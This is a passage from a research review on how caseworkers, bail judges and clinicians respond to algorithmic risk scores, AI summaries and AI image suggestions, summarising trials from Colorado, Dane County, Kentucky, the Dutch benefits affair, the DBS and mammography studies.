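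They did so even though the instructions described the scores as 95% accurate. Nobody told them how accurate the personnel officer was, so it is unclear which source deserved more weight. But if a real tool were 95% accurate, an office whose staff ignored it nine times in ten would probably be relying on it too little.

Study 2 also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score and dropped her when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when her name was Dutch. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042) and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who had misread the task.

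This bias appeared smaller with an algorithm's scores than with consultants' scores, though the difference could be due to chance. With consultants' scores, the share who dropped the teacher rose from 6.2% for a Dutch name to 12.9% for the Moroccan one. With the algorithm's scores, it rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The researchers had also expected an algorithm to make the bias worse, by giving prejudice an objective-looking excuse.

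The civil servants in study 3 reversed the pattern: they followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and they dropped the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often than the Dutch one (5.0% against 8.3%). They answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm to select families for fraud checks. A third of them named that scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance.

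Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination, at least for a while. The participants may also have given the answer they thought was expected, since they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government. Study 3 cannot show how the same people would have behaved a year earlier or later.

The task also made good judgement unusually easy. Participants made one decision, with no queue of other cases. The evidence against the score was in the same small table as the score, whereas real caseworkers have to find such evidence themselves.

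### Child welfare teams at work

Douglas County, Colorado, filmed its child welfare screening meetings soon after it introduced a risk score that worked like Allegheny County's 1-to-20 score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts covering 207 referrals. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral, going through the family's history and the new report before deciding whether to investigate. The county gave randomly chosen teams access to the score, and those teams looked at it only after forming a first view.

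When the score matched the team's own view, the team acknowledged it and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Caseworkers found middling scores useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the probability of removal for each score, but nobody discussed it.

Caseworkers discussed a score most when it contradicted the team's view, and they spent nearly all of that discussion on what was wrong with the score. They said that it gave too much weight to a family's past, was too sensitive to factors such as parental drinking, or missed the context. Some of these objections were sound, since the model did not use the new report at all, but others were mistaken. Several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. They had all attended a three-hour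 training session on the tool, but some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and both moved towards looking into the report. Across the referrals, they found no significant association between the score and the decision.

A score gives an office little protection if staff accept it only when they already agree. However, the transcripts do not record what happened to the children, so they cannot show whether the teams were wrong to keep to their own judgment. The caseworkers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were watching.

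#### Two trials with outcomes

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) did follow the children, in a different Colorado county with a similar tool. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children so that screening teams could see the score for some households but not others. The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. As in Douglas County, they saw it only after someone had read out the full report, and they were free to ignore it.

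Access to the score did not change how many families the teams investigated or lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. Yet hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, and an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations.

The statistical support is moderate. The index result is just significant (p = 0.046), and the injury result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills specified the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combined them. Still, all six improved, and children did no better than the control group when their teams tried to open the score and could not.

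If the effect is real, the score helped even though the teams weren't simply following it. They investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those who stayed well. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed since. An auditor who looked only at how often the teams agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

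The trial also provides some evidence on selective adherence. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but this gap nearly disappeared when they had the score. The whole sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Staff in Northampton County responded more directly to a risk score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,752 referrals, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest, and later maltreatment reports fell. The supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a ranking by risk bears more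 directly on that decision than on whether a particular phone call justifies a visit.

#### When the score was wrong

These trials measure the value of a score that is right on average, but they do not isolate the cases where it was wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County made it possible to isolate such cases. The fault caused some database queries to return zero, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none.

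Screeners coped well with scores that were too low, avoiding omission errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those with an understated score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the referrals sent for investigation, more than half of those with an understated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

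The screeners may not have noticed that the score was wrong. In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the fault did not affect families at random, and that the affected families may have been at higher risk in ways that were clear from the call. If so, screeners who listened to the caller would have made the right decision whatever the score. Most of the errors in the scores were also small.

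The results for scores that were too high are less reassuring. The software mistakenly labelled 41 referrals "mandatory". Staff overrode these labels more often than labels in general, as the first section reported. But the follow-up found that staff were more likely to investigate these referrals than similar ones without a label, and that these investigations were less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, neither difference was significant by the researchers' standard. The two comparisons are compatible if the label pushed staff towards investigating and they partly resisted. Following the label was also easier, because overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

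The follow-up found no evidence that screeners followed the score more readily for families of one race than another. Screeners investigated 62% of referrals involving Black children and 53% of other referrals. If the county had investigated the same overall share of referrals but chosen the highest-scoring ones by score alone, the figures would have been 66% and 51%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two reasons why the screeners did as well as they did. The screeners could still open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the model had treated it as zero, and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Fewer workers will have that experience as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a case study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions tracked the score more closely than those of senior workers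 who had done the job without it. Closer tracking is not necessarily worse, but a newcomer who has never screened a call unaided has less experience to draw on when the score is wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Public bodies have turned wrong automated assessments into official decisions on a large scale, which is puzzling if caseworkers are this independent. In one of the best-known cases, the scandal behind the third Dutch experiment, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm, with nationality among its inputs, to flag childcare benefit applications as high-risk. Officials then checked the flagged applications by hand.

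Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount that the tax ministry singled out tens of thousands of families, often because of their ethnic background. It wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the affair as an example of selective adherence, in which officials accepted a recommendation because it matched a stereotype. The Dutch data protection authority's ruling is consistent with this, since it found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc do not report how often officials cleared a flagged family. Without that figure, one cannot tell whether officials deferred to the algorithm, shared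 its bias, or had little choice under their rules.

Differences in the work can explain much of the contrast with child welfare. An Allegheny County screener had a caller's account and a set of records, which did not come from the model and could contradict its score. A tax official opened a file because the algorithm had flagged it, and nothing in the file would reveal that the algorithm flagged foreign nationals more often. Paperwork often has gaps, and a gap would seem to confirm the flag.

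The burden of proof matters just as much. A child welfare team needs a reason to investigate, so a high score without supporting evidence does not lead to an investigation. In a fraud check, the official may ask the family for more information, and the outcome can then depend on whether the family provides it. The official cannot tell a parent who lost a receipt from one who never had it. When the family has to prove its innocence, the flag can decide the outcome even if the official doesn't particularly trust the algorithm.

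Workload and targets can make caseworkers more likely to defer. The Colorado teams had several people in the room and about 12 minutes for each referral. They also had reason to question a doubtful high score, because every unnecessary investigation used time that another child might need. An office that counts completed files or money recovered gives its staff an incentive to accept the flag, since clearing a family takes longer and adds nothing to the total. A later section covers US immigration officers and their supervisors, whose high volume of cases raises similar questions.

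Training officials to recognise automation bias would do little to change any of these conditions. An office could do more by requiring positive evidence before it acts on a flag, and by having someone compare the flagged families with those not flagged.

### Summaries at the Disclosure and Barring Service

All of these caseworkers received a score or a flag. Many now receive a written summary of the file instead. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Almost 110,000 people are on its barred lists. The DBS says its decisions are often "very difficult and finely balanced".

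*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the transparency record that the DBS published in October 2026 for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. When an employer or another body refers someone through the online portal, the tool extracts what it identifies as the key information from the evidence documents, with a citation for each point. The summary is attached to the case when a triage caseworker first opens it. The caseworker still reviews the evidence and makes the decision.

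About 16 caseworkers use the tool to handle some 1,200 referrals a month, or three or four each per working day. If they do nothing else, they have roughly two hours per case, far more than the teams in Colorado have. The problem with a summary is the work needed to check it.

A score is a single claim separate from the evidence, so a screener can read the file, form a view and check whether the number fits. A summary contains dozens of claims about the evidence itself, and it affects how the caseworker reads everything that follows. The Colorado teams saw their score after hearing the report, whereas a DBS caseworker has the summary from the start.

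Citations let a caseworker click on a point in a summary and compare it with the source, but they don't help the caseworker find what the summary leaves out. Suppose one sentence on page 41 of a 60-page referral mentions an earlier complaint from a different school. If the summary omits it, every citation can be accurate and the caseworker still misunderstands the case. The caseworker can discover the omission only by reading the pages that the summary was supposed to condense.

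The automated safeguards have the same gap. According to the record, the software checks that each statement follows from the retrieved evidence and adds nothing unsupported. Illingworth points out that a summary can pass both checks even if the tool never retrieved the crucial page. This would likely lead to an omission error, where a case ends at triage because the summary contained no reason to take it further.

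An office also finds it harder to measure how staff use a summary than how they use a score. It can count how often staff override a score and, where it later learns the truth, how many of those overrides were correct. When a caseworker relies on an incomplete summary, there is no override to count and the case record looks normal. To find the error, someone has to read the whole file and judge which facts mattered, and experienced caseworkers may disagree about that.

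The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. Even if none of the roughly 140 real-case summaries had omitted anything serious, the true rate of serious omissions could still be as high as about 2%, or some 26 referrals a month. People also miss things in long files, so a useful test would compare caseworkers who have the summary with caseworkers who don't.

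The record lists over-reliance as a risk. The DBS addresses this with training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that all of these amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. That objection is too sweeping, because quality assurance can catch omissions if the person sampling the cases reads each file before its summary.

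One fair criticism of the mandatory review is that caseworkers who follow it save little time. They get a useful guide to the file but still have to read all of it. If triage becomes much faster, caseworkers are probably reading fewer of the pages.

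## Whether judges defer to AI outputs

Judges who set bail often overrule their risk tools, as child welfare teams do, but this has not reliably improved their decisions. In one large US city, researchers found that about nine in ten judges did worse than the tool they were overruling. Judges also seem more likely to follow a recommendation when it could shield them from blame, whether or not they find it convincing.

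### What a risk tool shows a judge

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge holds a short hearing to decide whether the arrested person can go home until the case ends, and on what terms. The judge mainly weighs the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

One common tool for this decision is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the printout that judges receive in Dane County, Wisconsin. It shows separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The scores come from a points system that uses the person's age and criminal history but not race or gender.

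The printout also recommends either a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which is money the person must deposit to go free. A separate formula produces this recommendation from the scores and local policy, including how much misconduct the county will tolerate.

The scores are predictions, but the recommendation is partly a policy choice, so two counties could attach different recommendations to the same scores. A judge who overrides the recommendation may think the scores are wrong for this defendant, or may accept more or less risk than the county does. The judge also has information that the tool lacks. In Dane County, this includes a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes details from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

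### The Dane County trial

Dane County hosted the first randomised field trial of such a tool. Clerks calculated the PSA in every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

| | Judge did not see the printout | Judge saw the printout |
|---|---|---|
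| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Matched when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Signature bonds, as a share of all decisions | 75% | 74% |

The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases when given the printout and in 70% without it. The printout therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, and the 75.5% figure alone would overstate how much the judge deferred to the tool. Even with the printout, the judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. The overall share of signature bonds hardly changed, so the judge became stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others.

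Some of the change may have come from close cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, ordering the signature bond.

#### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

To find out whether the printout improved decisions, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demand cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only the first mistake is visible, because once the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Allegheny County has a similar gap in its knowledge about the calls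 it screens out.

Randomisation solves part of the problem. The two groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people when the printout is available, the judge must be demanding cash from correspondingly fewer of them. The researchers can therefore calculate how the printout changed the total error rate, even though they cannot calculate the error rate itself:

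change in error rate = change in the share who got a signature bond and offended − change in the share who got one and did not offend

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes, 22.4% of all defendants got a signature bond and committed a new crime when the judge had no printout, compared with 21.3% when the judge had one. The share who got a signature bond and did not commit a new crime was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it. By this rough calculation, the printout lowered the error rate by about 1.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a more refined version of the method, found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found no sign that judges with the printout got better at overriding it in the right cases.

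The trial may understate the tool's influence, because the same judge decided cases with and without the printout. A judge who learned from the printouts which kinds of defendants the tool rated as risky could have applied that knowledge in the other cases.

#### Why better outcomes did not follow

The full trial ran until the end of 2019 and followed defendants for two years. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the results for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The printout had larger effects on some groups than on defendants overall. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% got signature bonds without the printout and 45% with it. But 28% of all defendants whose judges had the printout were later accused of a new crime, compared with 27% of the others. Missed court dates, days in jail and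 measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seems to have deterred hardly anyone, since the researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the judge's decision.

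If bail does not deter people, crime rates would have stayed the same however well the judges used the PSA. The PSA's weak predictions would explain why the judges also got no better at telling which defendants were risky, whereas a lack of deterrence would not. A judge cannot gain much from relying on a weak tool, so the trial is poor evidence of how judges would use a good one.

### Recommendations and blame

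A study from Kentucky provides stronger evidence that a recommendation can sway judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions there between March 2011 and June 2013. Court officers phoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether a points-based tool rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

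In June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which covered 90% of cases. The tool still calculated risk the same way. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points, while decisions in high-risk cases barely changed.

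Part of this increase might have come from the predicted risk levels, which the law also required judges to consider and some had previously ignored. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk label changed but the recommendation did not. This suggested that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. This is an increase of 5 or 6 percentage points, because judges were rarely lenient with these defendants.

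The recommendation also changed decisions about obviously low-risk defendants, about whom judges could have learned almost nothing new from the tool. Among defendants with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright thinks judges responded because the recommendation reduced their exposure to blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge. After the law changed, the judge could say that the state had recommended the release. The data fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure judges' fear of blame directly. Some judges may instead have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes.

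A judge with either motive can check the case carefully, doubt the recommendation and still follow it for protection, so neither motive is automation bias in the usual sense. A course on how algorithms fail would leave that incentive in place. The Kentucky study also does not show that judges followed the recommendation too much. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and Albright measured how often judges were lenient but did not test whether they became more accurate.

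Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied how bail judges respond to public scrutiny around competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow algorithmic recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little throughout.

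The timing suggests that these judges had not learned to trust the tool, since they would have had no reason to stop trusting it after the election. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain takes a visible political risk, whereas the public never learns whether a detained person would have behaved well. Oversight rules that threaten to punish officials for bad overrides could lead to the same deference all year round.

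### When judges override the tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether judges improve on the algorithm when they override it. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received a report with risk scores, a recommendation and details that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a full description of the charges. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

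The selective labels problem rules out a simple count of which overrides turned out well, and the researchers had no randomised trial. Instead, they used the fact that the court's shift system assigned judges to cases almost at random, so that each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Their method has four steps:

1. Some judges release nearly everyone in a given range of risk scores, so very few outcomes in that range are missing. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extend the trend to a release rate of 100%, which gives an estimate for the whole group.
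2. They repeat this for different cut-offs on the risk scale. They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released, compared with 13.8% of those the algorithm would release.
3. From these estimates, they calculate how much misconduct the algorithm would allow at any given release rate.
4. They compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who releases 85% of defendants, for example, competes against a rule that releases the 85% with the lowest scores.

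The last step keeps the researchers from mistaking leniency for poor judgement. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but releases more of them would match its performance exactly. Only a judge who ranks defendants differently can do better or worse.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points (15%) more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. The researchers estimate, with a wide margin of error, that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. These judges showed no useful sensitivity, in the sense used in the first section, because they overrode good advice at least as readily as bad.

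About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and they also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. Judges' relative performance was fairly stable between the first and second halves of their cases, so luck alone does not explain the differences.

The method depends on the trend continuing in a straight line up to 100%. When the researchers relaxed this assumption, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The comparison also considers only misconduct, which is reasonable here because the law requires bail judges to consider nothing else. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. A remaining weakness is that rearrests depend partly on where the police look.

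These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. But the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%, so some of the tool's extra mistakes may reflect the county's stricter cut-off rather than a worse ranking of defendants. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate constant. The two places also used different tools, and the one in Dane County predicted poorly.

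#### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm as often as the others. They also did not differ in experience, political party or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

Both groups also used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact was very informative about risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct.

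The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The better judges were less likely to demand money and more likely to set conditions such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges reported giving more to demographic factors such as race.

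Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which of the facts missing from the algorithm deserve attention. Such a course would teach judges more about bail, particularly which details of a case predict trouble, rather than give a general introduction to AI. The researchers did not test one, however, and the habits of better judges may not be the cause of their better decisions.

A court could not reliably limit overrides to its best judges instead, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. Any office that wants to monitor overrides has the same problem. If thousands of cases with known outcomes are not enough to rank 62 judges with confidence, a manager with a few months of records has little chance of ranking staff reliably.

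### Whether courts rely too much on risk tools

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in criminal courts and concluded that the research "does not suggest over-reliance". They note that risk tools have changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly and that judges often override them. They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the recommendations lost influence over time. If judges were becoming complacent, one would expect that influence to grow.

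The evidence from these courts supports part of this conclusion, since none of it shows judges approving whatever the software recommends. But the review does not list Albright's study among its sources, and the Kentucky results show that a high override rate is weak evidence against undue influence, because a tool can change many decisions even when officials reject most of its advice. Even after the law changed, judges required money bail from more than half of the defendants recommended for release. Yet lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about half, mostly because of the recommendation itself.

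Agreement rates can mislead in the same way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the Dane County trial who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but according to the trial's own table, decisions matched the recommendation about as often when it was not shown.

Frequent overrides are not evidence of good oversight either, as the mid-Atlantic judges' results show. For the same reason, the override logs that probation and pretrial officers keep (covered in a later section) are weak evidence of good oversight unless someone links them to outcomes.

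The research also covers only a handful of tools, nearly all in the United States and most of them simple points systems that judges can largely understand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for studies that follow judges for longer. Their finding of no over-reliance is best read as applying to these tools and courts.

### Generative AI in court

Far less evidence exists on generative AI, which produces text such as legal research and draft rulings. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same facts about each Dane County defendant that the PSA used, and had it choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did and made more mistakes overall. The model is now well behind the best ones, and it was not given the police account or the lawyers' arguments. More importantly, the test replaced the judge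 with the model, so it does not show how a judge would respond to the model's advice.

AI mistakes can get past a judge's chambers and into court orders. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, made public in October 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used generative AI to prepare orders that the judges later withdrew. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. The orders contained errors such as quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

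These were failures of procedure as much as of judgement, and Wingate responded by changing procedure. A second clerk must now review each draft, and staff must attach copies of the cases it cites. In July 2025 the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that relies more on the individual. The office told court staff to verify AI-generated material and warned against delegating core judicial functions to AI.

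In both cases, lawyers for the parties noticed the errors. Courts have an advantage over child welfare offices in catching errors, because the losing side has a strong reason to check a ruling and usually receives a copy. But someone without a lawyer may not know how to check a citation, and even a good lawyer cannot see what an AI summary led the judge to overlook.

Two known incidents cannot show how often judges miss AI errors, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted orders were sound or how many errors went unnoticed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excluded research on legal search and document drafting, and none of the bail studies tested judges using generative AI. An experiment could give sitting judges draft rulings with known errors and compare their corrections with those of judges who write from scratch. Without such results, claims that judges trust generative AI too much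 or too little are mostly guesswork.

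## Whether clinicians defer to AI outputs

Clinicians reading medical images seem to follow wrong AI outputs more readily than child welfare teams or bail judges do. Experience in the task makes this less likely, but even very experienced readers sometimes follow them. Clinicians also reject correct outputs, and in some experiments the AI alone did better than the clinicians using it.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

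The clearest early measurement comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from a simulated AI system. They used the BI-RADS scale, which guides whether a woman goes back to routine screening, returns early for another scan or has a biopsy. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

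| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct across all 40 images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer on 70% of the 40 images. By this rough calculation, the two less experienced groups did worse than if they had copied every suggestion, and the very experienced group did about as well. The inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so they showed no sensitivity in the sense used in the first section. They may have been a little more discerning than that, because a radiologist can reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one.

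As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the experiment did not compare these results with those of radiologists working unaided. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder, which would have lowered accuracy on them anyway. The run of correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, though radiologists would come to trust a good product in the same way.

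The simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the 40 test images, far more often than a hospital would accept. Radiologists might check a more accurate system less carefully, because they would have fewer chances to notice that it makes mistakes. The high error rate therefore does not necessarily exaggerate their deference.

### Cancers that a real AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compares mammogram readings made with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they examined the same mammograms with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas and scores them out of 100.

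The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate on these fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The extra misses were omission errors. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images when the readers had the AI.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers gave the correct all-clear 21% of the time unaided and 39% of the time with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram on which six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. The AI also marked areas on it but scored them only 35 and 10, and just two readers raised an alarm when using the AI. The low scores may have reassured the others.

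The round with the AI always came second, so some of the change could reflect practice or a different mood on the day. But practice should also have helped the readers find the missed cancers, and they found far fewer of them in that round.

The test contained many more AI errors than a clinic would see, so these results do not mean that AI makes screening worse overall. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading by two people found 5.0. A tool can increase the number of cancers found and still lead readers to miss some they would have caught alone.

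### What experience protects against

In the mammogram experiment with the simulated AI, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Their skill at reading images without AI may explain some of this gap, but a study of brain scans suggests it does not explain it entirely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, with and without AI. For the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, the same number as the very experienced readers. With the AI, the number fell to seven for the inexperienced readers but stayed at 19 for the very experienced ones.

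The inexperienced readers could therefore do this part of the task about as well as the experts, but they abandoned their correct judgements when the AI contradicted them. The study had only three readers at each level.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 doctors training in radiology. The doctors read 15 fictional breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to a set containing one version of every case, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the results.

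| Residents | Correct recommendation with a sound estimate | Correct recommendation with a misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4–5, after a breast imaging rotation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The junior residents' median confidence in the AI fell from 4 out of 5 when the estimate was sound to 3 when it was misleading, while the senior residents' fell from 5 to 1. The juniors noticed that something was wrong but often followed the estimate anyway. When residents graded a case correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time.

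The study used written reports instead of images. The senior residents had both more years of training and the specialist rotation, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. It also had no unaided group, so it cannot rule out that the senior residents' results were stable because they ignored the AI, in which case a good AI would not have helped them either.

#### The autism study

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that highlights possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, two with the software and two without. They were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong.

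Those figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The 40.0% comes from only 10 decisions. Trainees made four of them and got none right, while fully trained clinicians made six and got four right. For six of the 10 decisions, the researchers had failed to remove a sentence from the child's notes saying that the child had autism. Four of those six decisions were still wrong, which may mean that the clinicians believed the software over the notes, but when other participants judged the same child without the software, three of six were wrong too.

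Correct suggestions did not clearly help either. Participants were right 66.7% of the time without the software and 57.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They tended to be more confident with the software.

#### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of AI

None of these studies varied what participants knew about AI, so the differences between novices and experts come from knowledge of the medical task, or from things that come with it, such as being senior enough to disagree. A senior radiologist can recognise that a spot marked by the AI is a harmless fold in an artery, and dismiss the mark, without knowing how the software works.

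Task expertise seems to protect less well when the AI misses something, because the expert has no specific mark to examine, as there would be with a false alarm. The British readers had long experience and still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. Knowledge of AI could help, for example if readers know that an unmarked image is weak evidence of health or that a product often misses a certain kind of tumour. The trials with AI-trained physicians in the next section address whether it helps in practice.

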